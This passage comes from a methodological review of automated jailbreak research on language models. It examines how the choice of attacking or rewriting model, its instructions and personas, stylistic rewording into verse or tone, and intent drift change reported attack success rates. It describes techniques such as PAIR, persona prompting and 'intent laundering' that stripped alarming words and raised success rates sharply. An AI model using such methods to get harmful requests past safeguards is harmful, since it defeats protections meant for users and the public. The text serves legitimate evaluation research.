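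The results for each tone also include the share of requests that succeeded only after rewriting. For the curious tone on HarmBench, this was 9.0%, leaving 4.8% that succeeded in both versions. If these figures cover the same requests as the main results, about 5.6% succeeded in the original wording but failed in the curious one, for a net gain from rewriting of a little over 3 points.

### Rewriting back into a neutral tone

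Panda and Rai tested neutralization as a defence, with GPT-4.1 rephrasing each prompt before the target model received it. Attack success rates fell sharply. They take this as causal evidence that style itself, "rather than incidental paraphrasing effects", accounts for much of the attacks' success. The HarmBench averages seem consistent with this, since neutralizing the prompts lowered the rate from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the original 10.4%.

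The JailbreakHub results don't fit the explanation that GPT-4.1 removed only the tone that an earlier step had added. If it had, compliance should have returned to about its original rate. Instead, all 16 models complied less often with the neutralized requests than with the originals. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, complied with 59.6% of the original requests but only 14.6% of the neutralized ones. GPT-4.1 must have changed something that had made the original prompts effective.

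One possible explanation is that the original prompts contained jailbreak material, since JailbreakHub grew out of research on jailbreak prompts that circulate online. If the sampled prompts included role-play or other wrapping, GPT-4.1 could have removed it because it was instructed to use short, natural phrasing. GPT-4.1 might also have softened the requests or left out parts of them. The worked example in its neutralizing instructions changes the content by adding a reason for the request that isn't in the input.

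On MultiJail, 12 of the 16 models had higher ASRs after the same procedure than on the original requests. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 2.6% to 9.5%. The average difference in ASR between neutralized and original prompts, which roughly measures the rewriter's effect, was −26 points on JailbreakHub, +3 on MultiJail and less than +1 on HarmBench. The measure is only rough because the neutralized prompts had already passed through one rewriting step, but it shows that the effect of one rewriter with one set of instructions can depend heavily on the requests.

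Another weakness of the comparison with the styled prompts is that the paper doesn't state whether a neutralized request had one try or eleven. If it had eleven, this comparison is fair, but the one with the original wording is not. If it had one, part of the fall from 36.1% to 11.0% comes from the smaller number of tries. A single neutral version would then have succeeded more often on HarmBench than the average styled one (11.0% against 7.4%), which would undermine the claim that tone was responsible.

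### Paraphrase with no adversarial aim

Rewording might also make a prompt more effective by accident. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of jailbreak defences, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested semantic smoothing, a defence based on the idea that an attack depends on its exact wording and that harmless rewording will break it. The defence produces several versions of an incoming prompt by paraphrasing, summarizing, replacing words with synonyms and similar edits. The target answers each version, a judge labels the answers, and the majority decides.

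The audit tested six open-weight models on 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, with seven rewrites of each prompt. The mean attack success rate rose from 13.33% with no defence to 16.00%. Nearly all the successes came from two models: Microsoft's Phi-4, which went from 24% to 32%, and IBM's Granite 4.1, which went from 56% to 62.5%. The other four stayed between 0 and 1.5%.

The 2.67-point rise, from 13.33% (80 of 600 conversations) to 16% (192 of 1,200), could be due to chance. By a standard test, a difference at least this large would appear about 14% of the time if there were no real effect. The safer conclusion is that these rewrites did not weaken the attacks, although Pratap and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for a real rise, suggesting that a paraphrase occasionally puts a request into words that a model has not learned to refuse. The seven versions of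 a prompt also tended to succeed or fail together, which suggests that rewording seldom decided the outcome.

Self-denoised smoothing, a defence that rewrites prompts more drastically, had larger effects. It hides 30% of a prompt's tokens at random and has the target model fill the gaps. It again uses seven copies and a vote. Granite's ASR fell from 56% to 28%, far more than chance would explain. Phi-4's rose from 24% to 36%, a rise just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each model filled in its own gaps, so the rewriter changed along with the target.

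The prompts in this audit were already jailbreaks, so the results may not apply to plain harmful requests like those that Zhou and colleagues reworded. Neither study suggests that rewording alone could produce a rise as large as the one in the poetry experiment. Some of that rise could still come from the rewriter, because DeepSeek-R1's versions may have been written to mask the request, unlike ordinary paraphrases.

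### Different attacking models with the same method

The clearest evidence on how the choice of rewriting model affects results comes from iterative attacks such as PAIR. These attacks revise a prompt to get past the target model's safeguards, not to match a named style, so they measure how well the rewriting model finds jailbreaks. Rewriting a prompt as verse in a single pass may require different skills.

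*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports an early experiment on this question. The researchers attacked Vicuna-13B with 100 requests and up to 90 tries for each, changing only the attacking model. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of the requests, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%, although GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three. Mixtral needed 10 tries on average for each success, and GPT-3.5 needed nearly 29. The difference in skill was therefore greater than the success rates suggest, because a weak attacker can make up for much of its weakness with 90 tries.

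These figures are mainly of historical interest, and they are noisy. In a separate experiment in the same paper, what appears to be the same Mixtral set-up scored 93% instead of 88%. The 10-point gap between Mixtral and Vicuna is only twice that difference, so it could be noise. The gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is harder to explain that way.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, found a much wider spread. They gave four reasoning models the same instructions and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets to try to get answers to 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a reply with the maximum harm score for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for only 13%. These rates appear to count a request if any of the nine targets gave such a reply. When they sent the requests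 directly, no target gave a maximum-harm reply to more than about 4% of them.

This study used the same instructions, requests, targets and judges with Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1. The results with Qwen3 235B alone might have suggested that persuasive conversation poses little danger, while the results with DeepSeek-R1 alone would have suggested that almost any request can succeed.

### Capability and the attacker-target gap

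In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) examined whether such differences follow a pattern by testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 22 attacking models and 29 targets. They ran up to four attack methods, including PAIR, on each pair, using 50 HarmBench requests. They counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked, and used the result from each pair's most successful method.

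The researchers first trained each attacker further on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove its tendency to refuse, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. Some models then began to answer the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target, so the researchers added ordinary instruction-following examples. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, changed by at most 4 points. Instruction-following scores fell by as much as 18 points for two of the models, which might have made them worse attackers.

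An attacker's average ASR rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. For a single target, the researchers modelled the ASR with an S-shaped curve based on the difference between the two models' scores:

logit(ASR) = k × [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b,

where a and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and target, written as fractions, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The slope k determines how quickly success changes as the gap widens, and b sets the success rate when the two scores are equal. For the median curve, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79.

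If the target scores 0.60, the predicted ASR is 31% for an attacker with the same score (about that of Qwen2.5-32B) and 5% for an attacker that scores 0.30, like Mistral-7B. If the target scores 0.30 and the attacker 0.60, the predicted ASR is 80%. Two research teams could therefore run the same methods on the same target and report 31% and 5% because they chose different attackers.

Capability does not fully explain attack success, however. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, and the median curve leaves them out. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that these models had unusually heavy safety training. The relationship was also weaker for PAIR alone. The rank correlation between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its success was 0.67 on HarmBench and 0.62 on another dataset, ClearHarm, compared with more than 0.84 when each attacker-target pair kept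 its best result from all the methods. ClearHarm also produced consistently higher ASRs, so the curve predicts relative success better than it predicts the ASR for any set of requests.

An apparent difference between attack methods may partly reflect the model that writes the prompts. In a study by Panfilov and colleagues, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR when both used the same attacker models and similar numbers of tries. They attribute Crescendo's strong original results to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker, but they did not rerun it with GPT-4, so this remains a hypothesis.

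### Skill, refusals and unusable prompts

A weak result can mean that the rewriter wrote poor prompts, refused to write any, or produced text the pipeline could not use. These explanations have different consequences for a claim about style, but a single ASR doesn't distinguish them.

The capability study supports skill more directly than it supports the other explanations. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, and speculate that persuasion and insight into others are involved. The correlation does not establish this, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them. General capability is also only a stand-in for skill at writing attacks. In *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), the ASR on 200 requests was 1.5% with the original wording, 12% after rewriting by a Llama-3-8B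 not trained for the task, and 81% after rewriting by a model that was.

Many of the most capable models may refuse to write attack prompts because developers train them to avoid helping with attacks. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attack prompts for only 16 to 21% of 100 harmful goals, depending on the target. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Yet Crescendo had used GPT-4 successfully as an attacker, so refusal rates depend on the instructions as well as the model.

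Owiredu-Ashley points out that such refusals make a target look safer than it is, because the target never receives an attack. Even an attacker trained not to refuse declined to write a prompt in three of about 40 rounds against Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it never did so against the other two targets. With only five conversations per target, those lost rounds may have changed the result.

When a rewriter refuses some requests, the way a study counts them can affect the result more than the refusals themselves. In a hypothetical study of 100 requests, a rewriter turns 20 into poems and refuses the rest, and ten of the poems succeed. The attack success rate is 10% if the researchers count refusals as failures and 50% if they drop those requests. Neither figure is a good estimate of how well verse works as an attack. The first includes 80 requests that were never sent to the target as poems, and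 the second covers only the requests that the rewriter didn't refuse, which are probably the milder ones. Comparing that 50% with the success rate of all 100 original requests would make the problem worse.

Refusal can also be partial or take the form of confusion. Hagendorff and colleagues observed that Qwen3 235B often misunderstood its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. It also revealed its tactics to the target, despite instructions not to. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds, but only after obtaining a harmful answer. Safety training may contribute to all of these behaviours, though revealing tactics could equally be a failure to follow instructions. A count of outright refusals would miss most of these cases.

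Automated attacks usually require the attacking model to return its prompt in a fixed format so that software can extract it, and some attempts fail because the model doesn't follow that format. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, which introduced PAIR, suggests that GPT-3.5 did badly as an attacker partly because it was harder to make it use the right format, and partly because it had more safety training than the other two attackers. The paper didn't test these explanations separately. In the capability study, Panfilov and colleagues counted badly formatted attempts as failures because they considered them a result of the attacker's own limitations. Some of the smallest models also produced incoherent or repetitive text after the training that removed their refusals. Part of the link between capability and success may therefore come from the ability to produce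 a usable prompt.

Counting rewrites that break the required layout as failed attacks makes sense when the aim is to rank attackers. In a study of style, it can bias the result, because a rewriter may produce some styles less reliably than others. If a small model often breaks the layout when writing verse but rarely when paraphrasing, verse will appear less effective even if the target model would have answered every finished poem.

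## How much does the result change when the rewriter is instructed differently?

The same rewriting model can produce very different prompts under different instructions. In the poetry study, for example, DeepSeek-R1 may have disguised requests because its meta-prompt included an instruction to mask them. Most of the evidence on instructions comes from Feffer and colleagues, who reviewed the instructions used in earlier red-teaming work and then tested 45 versions of their own.

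### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions differ along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies the area of risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The texts range from a single line to more than 500 words. Some ask for bad behaviour in general, while others name a field such as cybersecurity and divide it into subcategories.

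Another dimension is guidance on permitted conduct, which tends to set limits for people but often tells models that no ethical limits apply. The remaining eight dimensions describe how the exercise is set up: the attackers' expertise, the target and how they reach it, their role, the evaluation method, the required output format, the limits on time or queries, whether attackers work at the same time, and their incentives. Two exercises can test the same system for the same kind of harm and share almost none of these features.

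### Forty-five sets of instructions

The experiment used five instruction texts, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It used texts written for people because instructions for models are usually tied to particular software and hard to revise one feature at a time. GLM-4.7-Flash adapted each text to the three risk domains (harm to autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) and the three levels of detail. The lowest level names only the domain, the middle level names a narrower area within it, and the highest adds one specific harm.

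GLM-4.7-Flash then drafted 100 requests from each of the 45 texts and refined them with PAIR. With five targets, this made 22,500 attacks. Some of the models' responses failed, leaving 20,812 valid results.

Unlike the studies of verse and tone, this experiment had no fixed list of base prompts, so the instructions changed what the attacker asked for. Judging by the published pseudocode, GLM-4.7-Flash received the 45 texts only while drafting requests, and PAIR then rewrote the drafts under its own standard instructions. The results therefore show how instructions affect a whole red-teaming exercise, largely through the choice of requests, but are weaker evidence of how a meta-prompt changes the rewriting of a given request.

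The drafts vary widely. One based on the AISI text is a request to explain climate change, and another is a request for a coffee-shop logo. Gray Swan wrote its text for security tests of computer systems, but one draft based on it is a request for a chat model to check whether a roof hatch opens without a key. PAIR may have turned some of these into harmful requests later. But if a request contains nothing harmful, a low ASR is little evidence of the target's ability to refuse.

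The table gives the ASRs across all five targets. The researchers sorted the 45 revised texts by word count and divided them into three equal groups.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate (%) | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Low 18.3, medium 16.1, high 17.3 | Assigned by the researchers |
| Worked examples | With 21.7, without 14.4 | Came with the original text |
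| Definitions of harm | With 15.1, without 18.7 | Came with the original text |
| Length | Short 18.0, medium 14.9, long 19.2 | Measured after revision |

The effect of detail depended on the domain. Between the lowest and highest levels of detail, the ASR fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% at the highest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models. This fits the results for GLM-5.2, whose ASR for physical harm fell from 13.9% at the lowest level to about 5% at the other two.

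But the levels also differ in subject. In the autonomy domain, the broad instructions concern people's control over their own decisions and identity, the middle level concerns copyright and other intellectual property, and the highest level adds a request for a long passage from a named novel. Each domain has only one narrower area and one specific harm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of precision from that of the particular topics.

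### Properties that come bundled with a text

Feffer and colleagues assigned the domain, the level of detail and the original text, so the experiment is good evidence that the choice of text affects the attack success rate. It is much weaker evidence about why, because, as they acknowledge, examples and definitions came with the texts.

| Original text | Words | Worked examples | Definitions of harm |
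|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan | 159 | No | No |
| AISI | 373 | Yes | Yes |

The AISI text has both examples and definitions, so it counts toward both the 21.7% average for texts with examples and the 15.1% average for texts with definitions. The other text with examples is Anthropic's, and the other with definitions is Meta's. If the valid attacks were spread evenly, the 6.6-point gap between those averages means that Anthropic's text succeeded about 13 points more often than Meta's. This difference contributes to both findings, because it raises the averages for texts with examples and texts without definitions, and lowers the averages for texts without examples and texts with definitions.

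Anthropic's and Meta's texts differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Anthropic encourages creativity and open questions on sensitive topics. Meta asks for a conversation, warns against clearly offensive wording and limits messages to 30 words. Some drafts based on Meta's text are only opening remarks, such as "I'm feeling really maxed out." These might have led to weak attacks even if Meta had left out its definitions.

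Feffer and colleagues offer a different explanation, that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary that may trigger refusal. This is plausible, but testing it would require adding examples to Meta's text, or removing them from Anthropic's, without changing anything else.

The comparison by length has the same problem. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacking model free to use its existing knowledge, long ones give it useful context, and medium ones constrain it without giving enough context. But the long group includes the AISI text, which is more than twice as long as any other, and at least one revision of Anthropic's text, so the long texts may have done well because many of them contained examples.

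### Do instructions matter as much as the target?

Feffer and colleagues compared these influences using a mixed model, a statistical model that combines fixed and random effects. It predicts the log-odds of an attack's success, the same logit scale that Panfilov and colleagues used for their capability curve. The prediction is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each of the four properties in the first table, plus separate adjustments for the target, the risk domain and the original text. These adjustments are called random effects because the model treats the five targets, for example, as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies.

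The estimated variances on the log-odds scale were 0.074 for the target, 0.046 for the risk domain and 0.021 for the original text. The square root of each variance gives a typical shift in the log-odds. A typical upward shift would raise an ASR of 17%, roughly the average in this experiment, to about 21% for the target, 20% for the domain and 19% for the text.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instruction choices account for nearly as much of the variation in ASR as the choice of target does, but in their figures the target adds more than four times as much variance. They base this conclusion on the variance of their model's predictions, which is 0.228 with no random effects, 0.243 with random effects for text and domain, and 0.293 with a random effect for the target. The last two figures both include the original 0.228, so text and domain add 0.015 and the target adds 0.065.

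But this comparison understates the influence of the instructions, because the 0.228 comes entirely from detail, length, examples and definitions. If all of it is attributed to the instructions, they account for much more of the predicted variation than the target does. The simple averages also suggest that instructions matter a good deal. Average ASRs ranged from about 11% for GLM-5.2 to about 20% for the older Mistral-7B model, and this 9-point gap is smaller than the estimated 13-point gap between Anthropic's and Meta's texts.

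The conclusion is reasonable for these five targets, but it isn't about wording alone. The risk domain is what the attacker asks for, so switching from physical to psychological harm changes the request itself, however the instructions are worded. Part of the effect of detail also comes from a change of subject. A study that fixes its base prompts and varies only the meta-prompt could find a smaller effect.

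The variance estimates are also imprecise, because they come from only five targets, five texts and three domains. Even if the researchers knew the effect of each domain exactly, the true variance across domains could plausibly be from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times as large. Choosing different targets, texts and domains could easily change how the three rank by variance.

The five targets were also fairly similar. They were three Mistral models and two GLM models, all with open weights, and four of the five had average ASRs between about 16% and 20%. When Feffer and colleagues added a proprietary frontier model that resisted attacks much better, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035. The rewriter's instructions may matter nearly as much as the choice between two similar models, but much less than the choice between a weakly guarded model and a well-guarded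 one.

These factors are weak predictors of whether a particular attack will succeed. The researchers report R², the proportion of variance explained, using a method for mixed models from *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017). The four instruction properties explain 6.2% of the variance, and adding target, domain and text brings this to 10.1%. Much of the rest reflects chance and differences between individual requests.

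### The results with a frontier model

Adding the frontier model as a sixth target did not change the direction of any finding across 24,965 valid attacks. For that model alone, definitions, detail and examples still predicted success, although detail and examples were barely significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.049). Length did not predict success (p = 0.328). It had been the strongest predictor in the main experiment, so its effect may depend on the target.

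In a separate test, Feffer and colleagues replaced GLM-4.7-Flash with a version of the frontier model, which revised the five original texts and wrote a new set of attacks. They analyzed 15,807 valid attacks on three Mistral models and the frontier target. Attack success rates were higher overall, and detail and length remained strong predictors (p < 0.001 for both). The evidence was weaker for examples (p = 0.083) and definitions (p = 0.182). The variance between the original texts rose about tenfold, from 0.021 to 0.207.

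The researchers attribute the weaker results to the adjustment for each text, which accounts for some of the same differences as the text's examples and definitions. When they removed the adjustment, all four properties became significant at p < 0.001, in the same directions as before. They believe this confirms the original findings.

But without the adjustment, any other feature that made Anthropic's text effective, such as its call for creativity, can count as an effect of its examples, so the result doesn't show that examples or definitions caused the differences. The adjusted analysis is more cautious and leaves open whether examples and definitions matter. The replication better supports the broader claim that the choice of instruction text can matter even more with a stronger attacker.

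The p-values probably also overstate the evidence in both experiments. The mixed model doesn't adjust for differences among the 45 revised texts, so it treats attacks drafted from the same text as more independent than they are. If one revised text happened to produce poor drafts, the model would count it as hundreds of pieces of evidence about the effect of its length or level of detail.

### Changing the instructions but not the requests

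*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* reports an earlier, smaller experiment in which Mixtral used PAIR to attack Vicuna. It used the same 100 requests with three versions of Mixtral's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. With the full prompt, the attack succeeded on 93% of the requests. The rate fell to 76% without the examples of adversarial prompts, and to 87% without the instructions to assess whether each attempt improved on the last.

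Mixtral scored 88% in the comparison of attacking models, so the drop to 87% could easily be noise. The drop to 76% probably isn't, because even compared with 88%, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, according to a standard test. The researchers also noticed that Mixtral's prompts became more direct and less creative without the examples. Allowing 90 tries per request probably hid part of the effect here too.

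PAIR normally divides its tries among system prompts based on role-playing, logical appeals and endorsement by an authority. When the researchers tested these separately, the role-playing version found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks against Vicuna. A study that used only the authority version, typically the least effective, could have reached a different conclusion about PAIR, even with the same attacker and target.

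*PersonaTeaming* (2026) varied the persona in the rewriter's instructions. GPT-4o rewrote the same selection of up to 150 HarmBench requests for six targets. The mean ASR was 15.3% with no persona, about 21% with a political strategist and 25.7% with a historical revisionist. Two ordinary-user personas gave 14.3% and 13.3%, close enough to the baseline that the differences may be noise.

The historical revisionist persona also moved requests into earlier periods, so the setting may have caused the increase. *PersonaTeaming* proposes that personas with explicit motives raise the ASR, while details such as age and family situation mainly make the prompts more varied. This remains a hypothesis because only two fixed personas of each type were tested. In another test, where the persona changed during the attack, the mean ASR was 22.3% for red-teamer personas and 16.0% for ordinary users, which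 fits the hypothesis.

Researchers can also search for instructions that raise the ASR. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. They generated 384 attacks, sent each 50 times, and looked for pairs with similar wording but very different success rates. GPT-4o used these pairs to write ten candidate additions to the attacker's instructions, and the researchers kept the one with the highest average ASR. The selected version did better than the original, though some of the gain may come from picking the best of ten. If a study tuned its instructions for verse this way but not its instructions for a neutral rewrite, the gain from tuning would look like an effect of verse.

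## Does the rewritten prompt still ask for the same thing?

A rewriter told to change only a prompt's style may also change the request. This intent drift can make a style look more effective than it is, because the target model might have answered the weaker request in any style. Feffer and colleagues similarly distinguish features of red-teaming instructions that change what they request from those that change only how they request it. Researchers have to check each rewritten prompt, because the same rewriter can preserve one request and alter the next.

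### How a request can drift

The table shows how a rewriter might change the earlier forbidden request, "Explain how to bake a layer cake." It also gives the likely effects if the judge considers only whether the target complied with the prompt it received.

| Change | Example | Likely effect on ASR | What a success means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | "What should a beginner know about baking a layer cake?" | Up | Something, if the reply gives the method |
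| Vagueness | "How do people make desserts?" | Up | Little, unless the reply covers layer cakes |
| Less dangerous product | "Explain how to make toast." | Up | The target answered a different request |
| Added detail | "Explain how to bake a three-tier layer cake in a small oven." | Up or down | The target gave forbidden help, perhaps more than the base prompt sought |
| Added justification | "I teach a baking class. Explain how to bake a layer cake." | Up or none | The target gave the recipe, but perhaps because of the reason |
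| Replaced words | "Explain how to make a tiered sponge." | Up | The target gave the recipe, but perhaps because of the milder words |
| Harmful part dropped | "Tell me the history of the layer cake." | Up sharply | Nothing |

Some of these effects reverse if the judge compares the reply with the base prompt, so the same change in what a prompt asks for can raise the attack success rate in one study and lower it in another.

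Some base prompts are harmless from the start. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the political requests from an earlier study in which target models complied with 31 to 52% of all the supposedly forbidden requests without any attack. A rewriter that drops the harmful part of a request adds more harmless prompts, but only to the rewritten set.

Replacing explicit words can greatly increase the attack success rate (ASR). In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite harmful requests without their most alarming words while keeping the intent. With one rewrite per request, the mean ASR across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. Milder vocabulary also helped some of the poems in the study by Sorokoletova and colleagues. Because the rewrites in *Intent Laundering* did not have to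 follow any literary style, their success supports the suspicion that milder vocabulary can produce much of what looks like a style effect.

However, the rewriter also moved some requests into fictional settings, so the change in wording may not explain the whole increase. A request about an imaginary kitchen may also ask for something different from the original. Golchin and Wetter therefore judged each reply against the original intent and required that its details work in the real world. If a rewrite asks for something different, the reply should then be rated safer, which lowers the ASR. This depends on the judge noticing the difference, though, and GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the replies.

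### The same topic but a different request

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how much drift can matter. The study is mainly about a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. The technique worked on some kinds of request but not others. To find out why, Jordan tested rewrites that kept a request's topic but changed what it asked for.

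Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models, then sent each refused prompt, except the openly harmful ones, to the same model four more times. This identified 400 model-prompt pairs in which the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 324 of these pairs, two classifying models both labelled the prompt "operational", meaning that a full answer would provide something usable, such as a procedure, script or template.

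A model then rewrote these prompts as "inert" requests, which ask only for an explanation or opinion on the same topic. For 265 of the 324 prompts, a suitable rewrite passed verification. Jordan tested each rewrite four times in fresh conversations, and two judge models from other companies labelled the replies. For 263 of the 265 rewrites, the judges never both labelled a reply a refusal. If every disagreement between the judges counts against the rewrite, the number falls to 257.

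Some of the rewrites would have received four answers in a row by luck, because the models had sometimes answered the original prompts too. Jordan estimated how many by treating each prompt's true refusal rate p as uncertain. If a model had refused r of n earlier tries, the chance of four straight answers is

E[(1 − p)⁴], where p follows a Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r) distribution.

The formula averages the chance of four answers over all plausible refusal rates. For a prompt that a model had refused in two of four tries, it gives about 12%. The chances for all 265 prompts add up to 29, the number expected to always receive an answer if rewriting had changed nothing (95% range 20 to 39). Even a generous estimate gives only 82, so luck cannot explain the 263.

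The 59 prompts without a suitable rewrite cannot explain the effect either. If all of them had failed, the rewrites would still have removed the refusals for 263 of 324 prompts, or 81%. A more serious gap, which Jordan acknowledges, is that the study had no control group of paraphrases that still asked for usable content, so some of the effect could come from a model rewording the prompt. Rewording is unlikely to be the main cause, because Zhou and colleagues and Pratap and colleagues found that it had much smaller effects on its own. The effect may be weaker for requests that models firmly refuse, because the prompts in Jordan's study were borderline cases that the models sometimes answered anyway.

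If a rewriter turned requests into verse and also changed them from asking for a procedure or script to asking for an explanation, the results would not measure the effect of verse. With a judge that checked only for compliance, verse would appear to overcome nearly every refusal. A judge that compared the replies with the base prompts would find few successes, because an explanation seldom contains the procedure or script that the base prompt asked for.

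Jordan also tested a change that resembles an added justification, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. The model refused 74.8% of requests with a socially useful purpose and 76.5% of those with a selfish one, a difference well within chance. A good reason may therefore have little effect on whether a model refuses, though Jordan tested only one model and included no requests without a stated reason.

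### How researchers check for drift

The simplest check is whether a rewrite still belongs to the same hazard category as the original. Bisconti and colleagues ran this check on their converted poems, and under 1% failed. They acknowledge that "minor semantic drift is inherent to versification", but a category check cannot show whether the drift was minor. Jordan's inert rewrites kept the topic of the originals, so most would probably have passed. The low failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the poems asked for the same things as the original prompts.

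Embedding similarity is a finer measure. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar wording or meaning tend to get similar lists. Researchers accept a rewrite if its similarity to the base prompt exceeds a threshold, with 1 as the maximum. Golchin and Wetter point out that no threshold is generally accepted. In their figures, nearly nine in ten AdvBench requests had a similarity of at least 0.85 to some other request in the set. Many of these were near-duplicates, but the researchers treated requests as duplicates only above 0.9. A rewrite could therefore become a different request and still pass a reasonable-looking threshold of 0.85. Yet a poem that faithfully restates the request could fail because it shares few words with the prose.

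A rewrite can also change the emphasis of a text even when embedding similarity is high. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) studied style edits to model answers. The average embedding similarity was above 0.9, but GPT-5 rated edits involving authority at only 0.717 for preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Two-way entailment tests whether the base prompt and the rewrite imply each other. It can catch a loss of detail, since a request to bake a layer cake implies a request to make a dessert, but not the reverse. It can also reject a faithful rewrite that adds a harmless backstory, because the base prompt does not imply the backstory. Metaphor is also difficult to test, because a poem may imply its request only to a reader who understands the image.

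*D-Judge* (2026) applied this check to rewritten replies and looked for pairs that passed it but received different harmfulness scores from a judge. It attributes the different scores to wording, which it says influences the judge even when the meaning stays the same. The check may also miss some differences in severity. *D-Judge* added a human evaluation to test whether the rewrites preserved meaning.

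Researchers can also ask a language model whether a rewrite preserves the original intent, but the answer depends on how they define intent. *LatentBreak* (2025) instructs the model to accept any prompt with the same general outcome, and one of its examples treats a story about a lost dog as equivalent to one about a pet. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A rewrite fails if it shares only the original's topic, or if it asks for prevention advice or general discussion.

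*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a scale from 0 to 100, on which 75 means that the main goal is the same but a minor constraint, parameter or sub-task has changed. The scale records partial changes in meaning, but a quantity that seems minor could be what makes a request dangerous. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) uses a multiple-choice test, which is less sensitive. A model matched attack prompts to the right request out of 22 about 87% of the time, but it could also have matched a softened prompt to the right request.

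Models may also classify the same request differently. When Jordan had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini classify 399 requests as operational or inert, their labels matched for only 76%. A model that has just processed the base prompt may also attribute that prompt's meaning to a vague poem, even though the target model will receive only the poem.

Back-translation avoids this last problem. A model that has not seen the base prompt restates the poem in plain prose, and the researcher compares the restatement with the base prompt. The same kind of rewriting can serve as an experimental control. As a check, it can fail because the restating model may add a request that a vague poem leaves out, or introduce other drift. For example, GPT-4.1 probably changed more than the tone when it neutralized the JailbreakHub prompts for Panda and Rai, although its instructions were to preserve the meaning.

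Human raters can consider all these differences together. Ideally, they wouldn't know which rewriter or style produced a prompt or whether the attack succeeded, because knowing could make them more lenient towards a style they expect to work. They also need some expertise, because a rater who has never baked might not notice that a poem asks for a pancake method instead of a cake method.

Human review can find drift that an automated check has missed. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem when they built *VEILED-SH*, a benchmark of messages expressing distress rather than a jailbreak test. They had language models rewrite messages for settings such as a support chat or a search box while preserving how serious each message was. A rewrite failed if it turned vague distress into a crisis or played a crisis down. They used an automated judge to exclude any model that failed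 more than 5% of the time, and three models passed.

Two of the researchers then reviewed 270 rewrites from those models and estimated a failure rate of 10.1%, about twice the limit. The automated judge may have missed real failures because the team had adjusted it over five rounds to reduce false alarms. The researchers may also have applied a stricter standard than the judge did.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave human raters more specific questions. Three annotators compared rewritten safety policies with the originals on six aspects of meaning, including scope and exceptions, and accepted a rewrite only if all three found every aspect unchanged. Raters of harmful requests might instead compare the product, the quantity and the level of detail. Of the policy rewrites meant to preserve meaning, 97% passed the first time, but a policy in plain prose is probably easier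 to compare with its original than a poem is.

### What to do with drifted rewrites

A researcher who finds drifted rewrites still has to decide how to count them. Suppose a researcher asks the target for 100 forbidden recipes in plain prose, and it gives 15. A rewriter then turns all 100 requests into verse, but 30 of the poems drift and ask only about the history of the dish.

The drifted poems come mostly from requests for the most strictly forbidden recipes. In prose, the target complies with only one of the 30 requests whose poems drifted, compared with 14 of the other 70. In verse, it complies with 24 of the 30 drifted poems and 28 of the 70 faithful ones. Suppose also that three of those 30 requests would have succeeded if the rewriter had written faithful poems for them.

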